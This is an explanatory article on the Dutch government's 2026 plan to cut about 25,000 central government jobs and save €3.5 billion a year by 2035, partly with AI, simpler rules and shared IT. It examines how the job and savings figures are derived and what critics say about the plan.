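# The Dutch government's 2026 plan to cut 25,000 civil service jobs with the help of AI

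## Who works for the Dutch central government, and who decides how many?

The Dutch cabinet plans to cut 25,000 civil service jobs by 2035 to make central government smaller and cheaper. Eric van der Burg, the state secretary responsible, set out the plan in a letter to parliament on 26 October 2026 (the October letter). Its methods include artificial intelligence (AI), simpler rules, standard IT systems and fewer advisory bodies. Central government grew from about 131,000 full-time jobs in 2021 to about 160,000 in 2025. These figures are in full-time equivalents (fte), so two half-time posts count as one job.

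### What central government comprises

The Dutch central government (het Rijk) consists of ministries, inspectorates and executive agencies. Ministries prepare policy and legislation. The Ministry of Finance, for instance, draws up the national budget. Inspectorates check whether companies and institutions follow the rules, as the Human Environment and Transport Inspectorate does in shipping and aviation. Executive agencies, such as the tax administration (Belastingdienst), carry out policy. The Belastingdienst is part of the Ministry of Finance, which largely explains why that ministry has 40,388 full-time jobs while the prime minister's Ministry of General Affairs has 528.

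These numbers come from the government's annual management report, Ministerie van BZK's *Jaarrapportage Bedrijfsvoering Rijk 2025* (BZK is the interior ministry). The ministry also sorts the jobs by kind of work:

| Kind of work | Full-time jobs, 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out policy | 112,167 | 70% |
| Making policy | 19,128 | 12% |
| Support | 18,141 | 11% |
| Inspection | 10,580 | 7% |
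| Total | 160,016 | 100% |

Policy advisers in The Hague, whom many people picture when they hear "civil servant", hold about one in eight central government jobs. The prison service alone has more than 11,000 operational posts.

The count excludes many public workers. The Ministerie van BZK leaves out the staff of municipalities, provinces and water boards, which are separate employers. The education ministry's 6,551 full-time jobs are far too few to include teachers, who work for school boards. Soldiers and civilians at the Ministry of Defence are also left out. Judges, who have a separate collective agreement, are not counted, but clerks and other court staff under the general agreement for central government are. The courts and bodies such as the Court of Audit account for 11,742 of the 160,016 jobs, although no minister directs their work.

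The total of 160,016 does not include employees of UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits. UWV is an independent administrative body (zelfstandig bestuursorgaan), which carries out a public task without being part of a ministry. The Ministerie van BZK includes only a few such bodies in its staff figures, namely some that have no legal personality of their own. UWV does have legal personality, so it is left out. The figure for the social affairs ministry, 5,042 full-time jobs, also suggests that UWV is not counted. According to *Eric van der Burg (VVD) wil minder transparante overheid*, an article on Joop, the opinion site of the broadcaster BNNVARA, UWV will have to shrink as well. Job cuts there would not change the total in the annual report.

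### 160,000 or 168,000?

News reports on the plan differ on the size of the workforce. NPO Radio 1's *Aantal ambtenaren moet binnen tien jaar met 25 duizend dalen* gives 160,000 civil servants. The news agency ANP, in Dagblad010's *Aantal rijksambtenaren moet komende jaren met 25.000 dalen* (2026), put the number at more than 168,000 in 2025, up from more than 139,000 in 2021. Van Dijck (2026) had already referred to 168,000 civil servants "in dienst" (employed) in a June motion in parliament, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Tony van Dijck*.

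The lower figure is the number of full-time jobs, and the higher one is almost certainly the number of people. The Ministerie van BZK keeps both counts. The count of people is always higher because somebody who works four days a week is one person but only part of a full-time job. In 2021 there were 131,132 full-time jobs and, according to ANP, 139,000 civil servants, or about 0.94 of a job per person. The ratio for 2025 is 0.95. Both ratios are consistent with a workforce in which most people work full time or close to it. The gap is about 8,000 in both years, so the higher figure could instead include an extra organisation of that size, but part-time work is the simpler explanation.

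The cabinet wants to cut 25,000 of central government's 160,016 full-time jobs, or 15.6 per cent. This agrees with the 16 per cent that Darroch (2026) reported in *Van der Burg plans to use more AI*, for the news site DutchNews. Dividing instead by 168,000, the number of people employed, gives 14.9 per cent but mixes jobs with people. Joop reported a cut of "one in five" jobs, which matches neither percentage.

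Some of the 1.9 per cent growth between 2024 and 2025 may come from a change in which parts of the organisation the Ministerie van BZK counts. The ministry made this change in 2025, when it also moved to a new data system. It recalculated the 2024 total with the new method and again got 157,019, but still used the old selection of organisations.

### How a savings target works

Each minister hires staff for their own ministry, within a budget that parliament approves. A cabinet that wants a smaller civil service can cut that budget by setting a savings target (taakstelling) on running costs, without fixing a number of posts. The target in force in 2025 had no goal for the size of the government, according to the annual report of the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (BZK).

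Running costs are what the state spends on its own staff, contractors, offices and IT. They exclude programme spending, such as benefits, subsidies, loans and payments to municipalities. In 2025 running costs came to €22.0 billion, or 5.2 per cent of net central government spending, and staff accounted for just over three quarters of running costs. Unlike the staff count, the €22.0 billion includes the civilian side of Defence and omits the courts. Dividing it by the staff count of 160,016 gives only a rough idea of what a job costs.

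With a savings target, the cabinet sets an amount and a year, divides the amount among the ministries and lowers their running-cost budgets to match. Each ministry then works out which tasks it will stop and which it can do more cheaply.

The previous cabinet, under Prime Minister Dick Schoof, followed this route. Its target started in 2025 and rises to almost €1 billion a year from 2029. Ministries wrote the reductions into their budgets in the spring memorandum of 2025, the government's mid-year budget update, and largely spared the executive agencies and inspectorates. According to the Ministry of the Interior (BZK), most ministries covered the amount for 2025 with one-off measures and spent the year preparing decisions that would take effect from 2026. The number of full-time jobs meanwhile rose by about 3,000.

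The ministries may have stayed within the rules despite that rise, because a savings target limits spending rather than staff numbers. A ministry can save money without cutting jobs, for instance by giving up office space. It can even save money while its staff grows. Contractors usually cost more than permanent employees, so replacing them with employees lowers spending but adds people to the payroll. In a written answer to parliament for the Ministerie van BZK in May 2026, Van der Burg acknowledged that hiring fewer contractors can increase the number of full-time jobs. New tasks also add posts. In the annual report, the Ministerie van BZK called it uncertain whether Schoof's target would reduce the workforce at all.

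The Jetten cabinet has added its own savings target of €1.4 billion a year from 2030, on top of the Schoof cabinet's. Of this, €0.4 billion is to come from greater efficiency and €1 billion from what the cabinet calls renewal of the civil service. Van der Burg set out the target in a letter to parliament of 20 May 2026, *Vernieuwing van de rijksdienst* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), and warned that the choices it requires may affect services.

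An easy way to meet such a target is to cut every department's staff by the same small share without reducing its tasks. Dutch officials call this the cheese slicer (kaasschaaf). Van der Burg has told parliament that he wants to avoid this and has spoken with each of his fellow ministers about it. His success depends largely on them, because they are responsible for their departments' budgets and tasks.

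### The Jetten cabinet and Van der Burg's post

Rob Jetten leads a minority cabinet of his own progressive-liberal D66, the conservative-liberal VVD and the Christian democratic CDA. The three parties won 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house in the October 2025 election. They need at least ten more votes there for a majority, and they have no majority in the Senate either. They therefore need opposition support to pass every budget and law that the plan requires.

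In June 2026 the lower house adopted two motions supporting the general aim of reducing the number of civil servants. Van der Maas (2026), of the coalition party VVD, observed in *Motie van het lid Van der Maas c.s* that the number had gone up in 2025 and that no detailed plan showed how and when each ministry would reduce it. The motion called for the government-wide savings target to be divided into goals for each ministry. Van Dijck, of the opposition party PVV, asked for a targeted plan to reduce the number of civil servants sharply.

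Van der Burg, a member of the VVD, is a state secretary (a junior minister responsible for part of a ministry's work) at the interior ministry. His portfolio is called Slagvaardige Overheid, which Darroch translates as "Decisive Government", but the post carries less power than the title suggests. The interior ministry coordinates how the other ministries run themselves. According to the Ministerie van BZK, in practice this means setting common rules and monitoring whether ministries follow them. Van der Burg can set a standard for buying software or renting offices, but he cannot abolish a post at the Ministry of Finance.

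### From coalition agreement to action agenda

The coalition agreement of early 2026, *Aan de slag*, included the savings target of €1.4 billion and a promise to shrink the civil service. Jetten and his deputies, Dilan Yeşilgöz of the VVD and Bart van den Brink of the CDA, then addressed an assignment letter, the *Opdrachtbrief Slagvaardige Overheid*, to Van der Burg, to the state secretary for the digital economy and to the ministers of Finance, the Interior and Economic Affairs. They signed it "Rob, Dilan en Bart" and told the recipients to treat the work as their first priority in a joint taskforce.

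The letter gave the taskforce five tasks: scrap or simplify at least 500 rules a year, make the civil service smaller and more productive, remove barriers between ministries, improve digital services, with Estonia as an example, and explore whether some independent bodies could come under the direct responsibility of a minister. The letter named UWV as a candidate for the last of these. Moving UWV could add its employees to the central government count without anyone being hired, which would make a reduction in the total harder to achieve, or at least harder to interpret.

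The taskforce held its opening meeting on 31 March 2026. On 26 June Van der Burg sent parliament an action agenda, Ministerie van BZK's *Modernisering van de overheid* (2026), which brought the work together under four lines of action:

- Simplify policy and regulation, with a simplification act every year and a target for each ministry.
- Provide excellent public services, digital ones in particular, so that people deal with one government and where possible receive what they are entitled to without asking.
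- Renew the civil service and raise its productivity, with less overhead and fewer staff.
- Break down the walls between ministries through teams that work across them. The review of independent bodies went into this line.

The taskforce was to pick two "breakthroughs" for each line, meaning limited problems on which it could show results quickly. Van der Burg also promised progress reports every April and October. An outside committee is to examine how the civil service works and make recommendations before the end of 2026.

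The job cuts grew out of the third line, which in June still had few numerical targets. Van der Burg wanted to reduce spending on contractors from 13.1 per cent of all staff spending at the end of 2025 to 10 per cent by the end of the cabinet's term. He also wanted a smaller share of overhead, meaning managers and internal services such as personnel and IT. In the core ministries, excluding their executive agencies, overhead made up half of all posts in 2023, and the aim was to move towards 35 per cent. AI was to help "where possible", and officials would look into using it for repetitive administrative work.

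Both goals are percentages, and a ministry can meet either without shrinking. On the number of civil servants, the Ministerie van BZK promised only that parliament would hear after the summer which norms the cabinet would apply.

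## What did the government announce on 26 October 2026?

On Monday 26 October 2026, Van der Burg sent parliament a letter with the promised figure. Central government should have an estimated 25,000 fewer full-time jobs by 2035 and cost €3.5 billion a year less from then on. The letter also included measures on rules, advisory bodies, offices, IT and purchasing. Van der Burg left the goals for AI and the details of the cuts until 2027.

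### Reports before the letter

The cabinet had announced part of the savings six weeks earlier, on Prinsjesdag, the September day when it presents the next year's budget. Jetten said then that government had to become smaller and more frugal, according to *Hoe haalbaar is het schrappen van duizenden ambtenaren?* (2026) by the current affairs programme EenVandaag. That day's budget memorandum (Miljoenennota) included an extra saving of €200 million a year in 2028 and 2029. The cabinet wanted to save this money by scrapping and simplifying rules, according to *Kabinet wil extra bezuinigen door regels te versimpelen* (2026), an ANP report published by Nieuws.nl.

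On 15 October the daily newspaper De Telegraaf linked the savings to AI. Its sources said AI could save an extra €200 million in both 2028 and 2029, according to the DutchNews summary *Dutch cabinet wants AI to help slash civil service* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The planned saving would rise to €1 billion a year from 2035. The sources also expected Van der Burg to present staffing targets soon, but gave no figures.

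The amount and the years match those in the budget memorandum, so ANP and De Telegraaf were probably describing the same saving and explaining it differently. Both explanations may be partly right, because software can apply rules more easily when they have few exceptions. Before a meeting with MPs, the outside committee on the civil service similarly said it expected AI to make government more efficient only if the government also tackled the build-up of rules and checks, Gore-Langton reported. Simpler rules are the better-supported source of the €200 million, because ANP took its explanation from the budget, while De Telegraaf relied on unnamed insiders.

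The figure of 25,000 came out on the morning of 26 October, after Van der Burg had given an interview to another daily, the AD. His spokesperson then confirmed it, according to Dagblad010. Van der Burg said in the interview that he expected the main gain to come from simpler policy with fewer exceptions. He said the cabinet should put fewer exceptions into its own bills and say "no" more often. He also said that the council of ministers had discussed the letter. Officials working for all 28 ministers and state secretaries could still comment on the letter, according to Gemeente.nu, a news site for municipalities.

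### The two headline targets

The October letter is the first of the half-yearly progress reports that Van der Burg promised in June, and it follows the four lines of the action agenda. The parliamentary monitoring site 1848.nl published its opening lines under the title *Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (2026). In them, the cabinet promises to make government simpler, smarter and smaller. It also promises a multi-year approach to the future of the civil service within half a year. The title of the government's news item that day used the same three adjectives, *Kabinet werkt aan slagvaardige overheid: eenvoudiger, slimmer en kleiner*.

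The savings start at €900 million in 2027 and rise to €3.5 billion a year from 2035 onward, according to *Netherlands to cut 25,000 government jobs as it turns to AI* (Stan, 2026), an article for the technology site The Next Web that draws on the news item. The €3.5 billion is an annual amount, although some Dutch reports mention it as "in total", which could suggest a sum spread over the whole period.

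The €900 million in savings for 2027 can hardly come from measures that the cabinet announced two months before that year began. Kram and Box (2026), in *Waarom bezuinigingen op ambtenaren veel geld kosten*, an opinion newsletter critical of the plan, point out that the €3.5 billion includes the Schoof cabinet's savings. Those were already under way and probably account for much of that €900 million.

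The figure of 25,000 jobs is Van der Burg's estimate. It is less firm than the amount of money to be saved, because a ministry that saves more on contractors or offices could meet its share with fewer job losses. Spread evenly over nine years, the reduction would be about 2,800 jobs a year, slightly less than the workforce grew in 2025.

Van der Burg also wants to spend money first. In *Staatssecretaris Eric van der Burg*, an interview for the magazine iBestuur (Van Trigt, 2026), he said the government had to save €3.5 billion and also work better, which required investment. New IT systems, for instance, cost money before they save any. The savings start in 2027, so ministries may have to pay for new systems while their budgets are shrinking.

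### Who is exempt and who bears most of the cut

The cabinet has exempted the police, defence and the courts. The cuts will vary across other departments, and some could lose 45 per cent or more of their staff, Stan reported, citing Bloomberg's account of the letter. The total of 160,016 excludes Defence staff, so exempting Defence protects none of the jobs counted in it.

Dagblad010's *Stevige kritiek vanuit Kamer op plan voor minder ambtenaren* (2026) reports that most of the cut falls on ministries, inspectorates and executive agencies. Those three groups make up nearly all of central government, so this gives little idea of how the cabinet will divide the cut among them. According to Van Trigt, a large part of the savings target lies with the organisations that carry out policy. Van der Burg wrote in the letter that this made sharp choices more necessary.

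The cabinet can hardly meet its target without cutting jobs at the executive agencies. Only about 19,000 full-time jobs involve making policy, so abolishing all of them would still leave it almost 6,000 short. Including the agencies is one of the main changes from the Schoof cabinet's target, which largely spared them. Darroch expected cuts at the tax administration and UWV, although both are already under strain.

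The cabinet has set one limit, at least in principle, which is that a smaller government should not have less of the core knowledge it needs. It wrote this in a letter to parliament of 9 October, which 1848.nl published as *Reactie op adviezen deskundige overheid* (2026). The cabinet wants to reduce needless complexity, overhead and dependence on outsiders, and build up the expertise of its own staff. This could protect specialists from the cuts, but the cabinet would first have to decide which knowledge is essential.

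### Scrapping and simplifying rules

The cabinet has committed to scrapping or simplifying at least 500 rules a year. In a letter of 8 October, which 1848.nl published as *500 Regel-aanpak* (2026), it wrote that residents and businesses find government large, complicated and too slow. Van der Burg also links simpler rules to the job cuts, and has criticised what he calls "exceptions to exceptions".

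Staff have to check whether an exception applies to an applicant and explain it to people who ask. Programmers have to build it into the IT system, and lawyers may have to defend its use when an applicant objects. Removing an exception can therefore save an executive agency work even if the benefit or permit remains.

However, the number of rules scrapped is a poor measure of the work saved. Removing a rule that nobody applies counts towards the 500 but saves no time, while simplifying one condition in a large benefit scheme could affect thousands of decisions. Van der Burg said in a parliamentary debate that he did not want to scrap only rules that were no longer used, and that he mainly wanted changes that helped people (Dagblad010, *Kamer wil slagvaardige overheid, wat dat betekent niet duidelijk*, 2026).

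By the time of that report, in early December, he was aiming for 750 rules by the end of 2027. That matches the cabinet's promise of 500 a year if the count starts in mid-2026, around the time of the action agenda, but falls short if it starts with the coalition agreement early that year.

The main legal instrument is a yearly simplification act, which should let the cabinet change rules faster, partly by shortening public consultation. Simplification starts at the ministries of Justice and Security; Climate and Green Growth; Education, Culture and Science; and Housing and Spatial Planning, according to Nieuws.nl's *Regels versimpelen start bij vier ministeries* (2026). The Ministry of Finance, which has a quarter of all central government jobs, is not among them.

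The cabinet is also considering rules that lapse on a fixed date unless somebody decides to keep them. Officials would then have to justify keeping a rule instead of justifying its removal. In a September letter on the simplification act, published by 1848.nl, the cabinet said it would address this idea in the October letter.

### Fewer advisory bodies

Central government has 28 permanent advisory councils and about 150 advisory committees. Van der Burg gave a total of 176 in the AD, which would mean 148 committees. He wants fewer of both and has promised targets before the end of 2026.

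The permanent councils advise on policy and legislation under article 4 of the Framework Act on Advisory Councils (Kaderwet adviescolleges). The same act covers the data protection authority, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights and the Electoral Council, according to a September letter that 1848.nl published as *Overzicht geraamde uitgaven aan adviescolleges die adviseren over beleid en wetgeving 2026-2031* (2026). These three do much more than give advice; the data protection authority, for example, supervises how organisations use personal data. A target based on the number of bodies would give it the same weight as a small committee that meets a few times a year.

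The permanent councils are also harder to abolish than the committees. A law establishes each council, so the cabinet needs opposition support to abolish one.

In November, Keijzer and Stoffer (2026) proposed one possible target in *Motie van de leden Keijzer en Stoffer*, asking for a plan to halve the tasks and full-time jobs of advisory bodies across central government. The lower house rejected the motion by 79 seats to 71, according to Kamerstem's *In de aangekondigde plannen Slagvaardige Overheid ook een plan opnemen over halvering* (2026). Van der Burg's VVD voted for it and its coalition partners D66 and CDA voted against, so the cabinet parties may find it difficult to agree on a large reduction.

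### Fewer policy evaluations

The government carries out roughly 400 policy evaluations a year and wants far fewer, Stan reported. These studies examine whether a law or programme has had the intended effect and what it has cost. Even when an outside bureau does the research, ministry officials spend time commissioning it, supplying the data, reading the drafts and writing the cabinet's response to parliament.

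The cabinet has not said how many evaluations it will end or how it will choose them. The choice matters for the rest of the plan, because evaluations are one way ministries learn that a scheme does not work and can be stopped. Combining small studies or dropping routine ones would do little harm, but ending evaluations of expensive programmes could make it harder to find the tasks that central government should give up.

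### Offices

The most precise measure is a move to 0.5 workplaces per employee in government offices, or one workplace for every two people. This norm applies to the office portfolio as a whole, according to a sentence from the letter quoted in *De Voortgangsbrief Slagvaardige Overheid* (Van Houwelingen, 2026), a set of written questions to Van der Burg. One building can therefore have more desks per person if another has fewer. Ministries may depart from the norm for security reasons arising from NATO or EU obligations. Van Houwelingen, an MP for the opposition party FVD, asked which obligations these were.

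Sharing desks should leave some buildings empty, and the government plans to sell the surplus. The office portfolio has about 140 buildings with more than two million square metres of floor space. The government rents some of these buildings and can save money on them only by ending the lease. The job cuts would free more space. If all 25,000 were office jobs, the government would need 12,500 fewer workplaces under the new norm.

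Progress has been slow. The government's floor space fell by 52,000 square metres, or 1 per cent, in 2025, according to the Ministerie van BZK. The cabinet also wants to scale back facilities at the ministries. Savings on buildings and facilities lower running costs and so count towards the €3.5 billion, but they remove few jobs apart from those of the people who manage the buildings.

### IT and purchasing

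Ministries are to use standard IT systems. An organisation that keeps its own system for, say, personnel records or document storage needs people to maintain it, secure it and connect it to other systems. With a shared system, one team can do that work for several ministries. Switching is expensive, however, because staff have to transfer the data and adapt their procedures, and the old and new systems run side by side for a time.

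In written questions and answers from May (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*), Kisteman and Van der Burg (2026) had already discussed uniform operations, shared IT and fewer contractors as ways to control the size of the civil service.

Departments will also buy together more often and set fewer requirements for suppliers. Joint purchasing saves work because one team can run a tender for several departments, and a larger order may bring a lower price. Fewer requirements make a tender quicker to write and easier to answer. The cabinet also wants to use Dutch and European suppliers where it can, so that government does not depend on technology from outside Europe. This preference may make purchasing harder, because it adds a condition and could reduce the choice of products.

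### Requests for government information

Van der Burg also wants to tighten the Open Government Act (Wet open overheid, or Woo), under which anyone can ask for government documents. According to Darroch, he wrote in the letter that requests were often so broad that officials no longer knew what information people wanted. To answer a broad request, officials may have to search years of emails and messages, read what they find and remove personal or confidential details.

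Narrower requests would reduce that work, but they could also make it harder for journalists and citizens to find out what happened inside a ministry, because outsiders often do not know which document they need until they have seen others. Parliament would have to approve any change to the act.

### What the cabinet has decided and what comes next

The savings are the most definite part of the plan, because the cabinet has set amounts and years for them and the Schoof cabinet's share is already in the ministries' budgets. Parliament still has to approve those budgets every year.

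Van der Burg can introduce the office norm, standard IT and joint purchasing largely through his ministry's common rules, although the other ministers have to carry them out. The other measures are further from a decision. He needs new legislation to reduce the number of permanent advisory councils, make the information act stricter and change any rule that is part of a law. The cabinet has only given a direction on evaluations.

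The largest gap concerns the work that will stop. Van der Burg admitted that greater efficiency could not make up for all the lost jobs and that the government would have to do some things less or not at all, according to Darroch. He has not yet named those tasks. Tom Lash, who covers government for the news site De Correspondent, objected on NPO Radio 1 that the cabinet was taking the money away first and looking for efficiencies afterwards. The dates support his description, because most of the plans on how to save come after the targets:

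| When | What is due |
|---|---|
| Before the end of 2026 | Targets for reducing advisory councils and committees; recommendations from the outside committee on the civil service |
| 2027 | Savings of €900 million |
| First quarter of 2027 | Goals and savings plans for the use of AI |
| By late April 2027 | Multi-year approach to the future of the civil service; next half-yearly progress report |
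| Spring 2027 | Spring memorandum with the details of the cuts |
| End of 2027 | 750 rules scrapped or simplified |
| 2028 and 2029 | Extra savings of €200 million a year from the September budget |
| 2035 | An estimated 25,000 fewer full-time jobs; savings of €3.5 billion a year from then on |

The AI goals are due shortly before the spring memorandum. If the cabinet keeps to this schedule, ministers can use the expected savings from AI when they divide the cuts. If the goals are late, ministries will have to plan smaller budgets without knowing how much work AI can take over.

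Later cabinets will have to make many of the cuts. The lower house normally serves four years, so the Netherlands will probably hold at least two elections before 2035. A new coalition could change the amounts and the number of jobs to be cut.

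## How do 25,000 jobs and €3.5 billion fit together?

The €3.5 billion is the total of three savings targets that two cabinets set between 2024 and 2026. The 25,000 figure is Van der Burg's estimate of how many jobs ministries would cut to meet those targets. That works out to €140,000 per job, much more than an average civil servant costs, so ministries would also have to save on contractors, offices and IT.

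### Where the €3.5 billion comes from

The oldest part is the Schoof cabinet's savings target, which rises to about €1 billion a year in 2029. Uitermark (2025), then interior minister, explained the calculation to parliament in *Beantwoording vragen schriftelijk overleg Vaste commissie Binnenlandse Zaken inzake ambities Regeerakkoord taakstelling*. She said the civil service had grown by about 22 per cent between 2018 and 2022, and the cabinet concluded that there should be room to save the same percentage. It took 22 per cent of the running costs of the core ministries, which exclude the executive agencies, and added a reduction for contractors, for a total of €1 billion.

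The 22 per cent therefore measured past growth rather than the work that ministries could drop. It also applied to only a small part of central government. If it had produced the whole €1 billion, the core ministries' running costs would have been about €4.5 billion, a fifth of central government's €22.0 billion in 2025. The €1 billion also included the reduction for contractors, so the core ministries' costs must have been lower still.

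The Jetten cabinet added the other two parts, the target in its coalition agreement and the extra saving in the September budget. Nieuws.nl reported that the extra saving is €200 million a year in 2028 and 2029, nothing in 2030, and €200 million again from 2031, rising to the full amount in 2035.

| Savings target | Full amount per year | Reached in |
|---|---|---|
| Schoof cabinet | about €1.0 billion | 2029 |
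| Jetten coalition agreement | €1.4 billion | 2030 |
| September 2026 budget | €1.0 billion | 2035 |
| Total | about €3.4 billion | 2035 |

The total matches the €3.4 billion in Dagblad010's *Ambtenarenbezuinigingen* (2026), an ANP report from six days before the October letter. The letter's figure is €3.49 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Plan Estimates 25,000 Fewer Central-Government FTEs* (2026). Rounding in the three parts could explain most of the difference.

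The Jetten cabinet itself is therefore responsible for about 70 per cent of the saving. The three targets add up to about €2.6 billion in 2031, which leaves more than €0.8 billion for the following four years.

### What €140,000 a job includes

Figures in the annual report on central government suggest that a civil servant cost about €91,000 on average in 2025. Staff spending was about €16.7 billion of the €22.0 billion in running costs. Contractors took 13.1 per cent of staff spending, which left some €14.5 billion for 160,016 full-time jobs. The average is approximate because the spending and the job count do not cover quite the same organisations.

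Cutting 25,000 jobs at €91,000 each would save about €2.3 billion a year. The other €1.2 billion, roughly a third of the total, would have to come from contractors, offices, IT and other costs. If ministries mainly cut well-paid posts, at €105,000 each for example, they would still need about €0.9 billion, or a quarter of the total, from elsewhere. Pay will also rise before 2035. If the cabinet does not adjust the €3.5 billion for wages, each job cut will cover more of it by then.

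All running costs, including offices, IT and contractors, come to about €137,000 per full-time job, which is close to €140,000. In other words, €3.5 billion is 15.9 per cent of running costs and 25,000 is 15.6 per cent of jobs. Van der Burg may have reached his estimate by assuming that running costs and staff shrink at the same rate, though the match could also be a coincidence. Either way, for both figures to come true, spending on contractors, buildings and IT must fall about as fast as the number of civil servants.

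Contractors are the easiest place to find savings. Their share of staff spending already fell from 15.4 per cent at the end of 2024 to 13.1 per cent a year later, according to a government letter of May 2026 on 1848.nl. Reducing it to the cabinet's goal of 10 per cent would save about €0.5 billion a year at the 2025 level of spending. About €0.7 billion would then have to come from offices, IT and other material costs, which is 13 per cent of what central government now spends on them. Cutting IT spending will be hard because Van der Burg wants to invest in IT first.

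The €0.5 billion is also a gross amount, because a ministry that replaces a contractor with an employee saves only the difference in cost. If 2,000 contractors joined the payroll, ministries would have to cut 27,000 other jobs to reduce the total by 25,000.

### 35,000 or 25,000?

The magazine iBestuur, which published Van Trigt's interview with Van der Burg, headlined another article "Niet 35.000, maar 25.000 ambtenaren minder" (not 35,000 but 25,000 fewer civil servants). The 35,000 could come from either of two simple calculations, though neither is certain. Dividing €3.5 billion by €100,000, a round figure for the cost of a civil servant, gives exactly 35,000. Applying the Schoof cabinet's 22 per cent to 160,000 jobs gives 35,200.

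The first calculation assumes that the whole saving comes from civil servants' pay. If so, at an estimated €91,000 a job, ministries would have to cut more than 38,000 jobs. The figure of 25,000 is more optimistic for staff because it assumes that a large part of the saving comes from cutting other costs.

Cutting 25,000 jobs from the level at the end of 2025 would leave about 135,000 full-time jobs, still some 4,000 more than in 2021. If the workforce keeps growing, ministries will have to cut more than 25,000 jobs to reach that number.

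### The percentages in circulation

Reports on the plan contain at least seven percentages, which refer to different things:

| Percentage | Source | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | Kram and Box | Staff to whom the cut applies, according to the newsletter |
| 15% | 25,000 divided by the staff number in Dagblad010 | 168,000 people |
| 16% | Darroch | 160,016 full-time jobs |
| One in five | Joop | Possibly the jobs that are not exempt |
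| Almost 30% | Dagblad010, citing NRC | Staff budgets of Education and of Economic Affairs |
| 36% | Dagblad010, citing NRC | Staff budget of the Interior |
| 20% often, up to 45% | Kram and Box | Apparently staff at individual ministries |

The 11 per cent figure is the hardest to explain. If 25,000 jobs were 11 per cent of the staff covered by the cut, it would cover about 227,000 people, far more than all of central government employs. Leaving out exempt organisations should raise the percentage above 16. Kram and Box may have counted organisations outside central government, such as UWV, but they do not say what total they used.

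Joop's "one in five" fits better once the exempt organisations are left out. Van der Burg mentioned the police, defence and the courts in October. Dagblad010 also lists the public prosecution service, the prison service, the embassies and the costs of earthquake damage in Groningen, the province where gas extraction caused tremors. Excluding the courts and similar bodies and the operational posts in the prison service leaves about 137,000 jobs, so a cut of 25,000 would be 18 per cent. Excluding prosecutors and embassy staff as well would bring the share closer to 20 per cent.

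### Why some ministries face a much larger cut

The newspaper NRC calculated from the budgets the cabinet sent to parliament in September that money for staff falls by almost 30 per cent at Education and at Economic Affairs, and by 36 per cent at the Interior, Van der Burg's own ministry. ANP's summary in Dagblad010 said that civil servants at these ministries ran the greatest risk of losing their jobs. That is plausible, although 30 per cent less money need not mean 30 per cent fewer staff. According to the same report, the Jetten cabinet's plans explain only part of the decline in staff budgets.

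These differences exist even though D66, VVD and CDA agreed in the coalition talks that every ministry should save the same percentage of its spending on civil servants. The exemptions raise the percentage for the other ministries. If five ministries each spend €100 million on staff and together have to save €80 million, each saves 16 per cent. If one of them is exempt, the other four have to save the €80 million out of €400 million, which is 20 per cent.

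The Schoof cabinet's target probably widens the gap, because the cabinet divided the cuts in proportion to the running costs of the core ministries. A ministry that spends most of its staff budget on its core would lose a larger share of that budget than the Ministry of Finance, where most people work for the tax administration.

Small ministries can lose a large percentage of their jobs even if the overall cut is 16 per cent. The education ministry has 6,551 full-time jobs, so a 30 per cent reduction there would remove about 2,000, or 8 per cent of the 25,000. Most of the cuts have to come from larger organisations, even if the percentages there are lower.

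It is less clear what the 45 per cent figure refers to. Kram and Box write of reductions of up to 45 per cent at some ministries, while Bloomberg reported that the letter described cuts of 45 per cent or more of staff. The cabinet divides money rather than jobs among the ministries, so this figure too may have started as a percentage of the budget.

On 5 November, five MPs from the opposition party PRO, including Moorman, asked the education minister whether NRC's figure of 30 per cent was correct and, if not, what the right forecast was. They also asked how the cut would affect the ministry's executive work.

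### The objection to starting from an amount

Frits van der Meer, an emeritus professor who studied public services, thinks the cabinet has the order wrong. He told EenVandaag that the cabinet should first examine which staff had joined each ministry in the past six years, why, and what they had achieved. Politicians could then debate whether that work was worth keeping. He called it "buitengewoon raar" (extremely odd) to begin with an amount of money or a number of jobs. Tom Lash of De Correspondent raised the same objection on NPO Radio 1, saying he first wanted a clear analysis of where government could be more efficient.

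The history of the Schoof cabinet's target supports them. Uitermark confirmed that the cabinet had not considered setting conditions for an analysis of how the ministries had grown. D66 MPs also asked why it had not used research on productivity to divide the saving, citing the argument in an article on the economics site Me Judice that higher productivity could pay for the cuts. Uitermark answered that the article had appeared after the cabinet had put the target into the budgets, but also mentioned a similar study from October 2021. So some analysis was available in time, but the cabinet still divided the saving by the size of each ministry's budget.

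Some of Van der Meer's objections are weaker than others. He warned of staff shortages and asked whether the cabinet wanted to take the jobs from the prisons, judges' support staff or the work in Groningen. But the coalition parties had already put the prison service, the courts and the costs of earthquake damage in Groningen on their list of exemptions. His other examples, the aftermath of the childcare benefits scandal and the public works agency Rijkswaterstaat, are not on that list.

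There is also a case for setting the amount first, because a minister who loses money only after showing which staff are unnecessary has little reason to find them. Uitermark argued that earlier savings targets had imposed discipline and helped to control costs. Arend Kisteman, an MP for the VVD, said he trusted this plan more than earlier ones because of its "keiharde doelstelling" (rock-hard target). André Flach of the Christian party SGP replied that the cabinet had not made anything happen yet just by naming a number, Dagblad010 reported. The recent record supports Flach, since the workforce kept growing after the Schoof cabinet's target took effect.

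Van der Burg does not dispute that the choices have yet to be made. On the day of the letter he declined to name the departments he had in mind, and the details are due in the spring memorandum of 2027. He told Van Trigt that it was better to decide on the merits where government should invest and what it should do less of. Eduard Schmidt, who teaches public administration, told NPO Radio 1 he doubted that doing the same work with less money would produce the savings, but noted that Van der Burg had also promised strategic choices. Schmidt said those choices are politically sensitive and will depend on Van der Burg's leadership.

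The coalition agreement makes such choices harder. If every ministry has to save the same percentage, ministers can judge their own tasks on their merits and decide which to end, but the cabinet cannot decide that one ministry's work matters more than another's. The cabinet can still change the division in the spring memorandum, but if one ministry saves less, the others will have to save more, and their ministers would have to agree.

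## Why does the cabinet want fewer civil servants, and why did earlier cuts fail?

The cabinet gives five reasons for a smaller civil service: its fast growth, its cost, the shortage of workers elsewhere, rules that are too complicated to carry out, and falling trust in government. Earlier cabinets that tried to shrink it usually saved less than planned, mainly because new policies needed new staff and ministries could hire contractors instead of employees.

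### Growth since 2018

From 2000 to 2018, central government had between 115,000 and 125,000 full-time jobs, according to EenVandaag. The number rose by 38 per cent from 2018 to 2024 and by another 1.9 per cent in 2025, a total increase of about 41 per cent.

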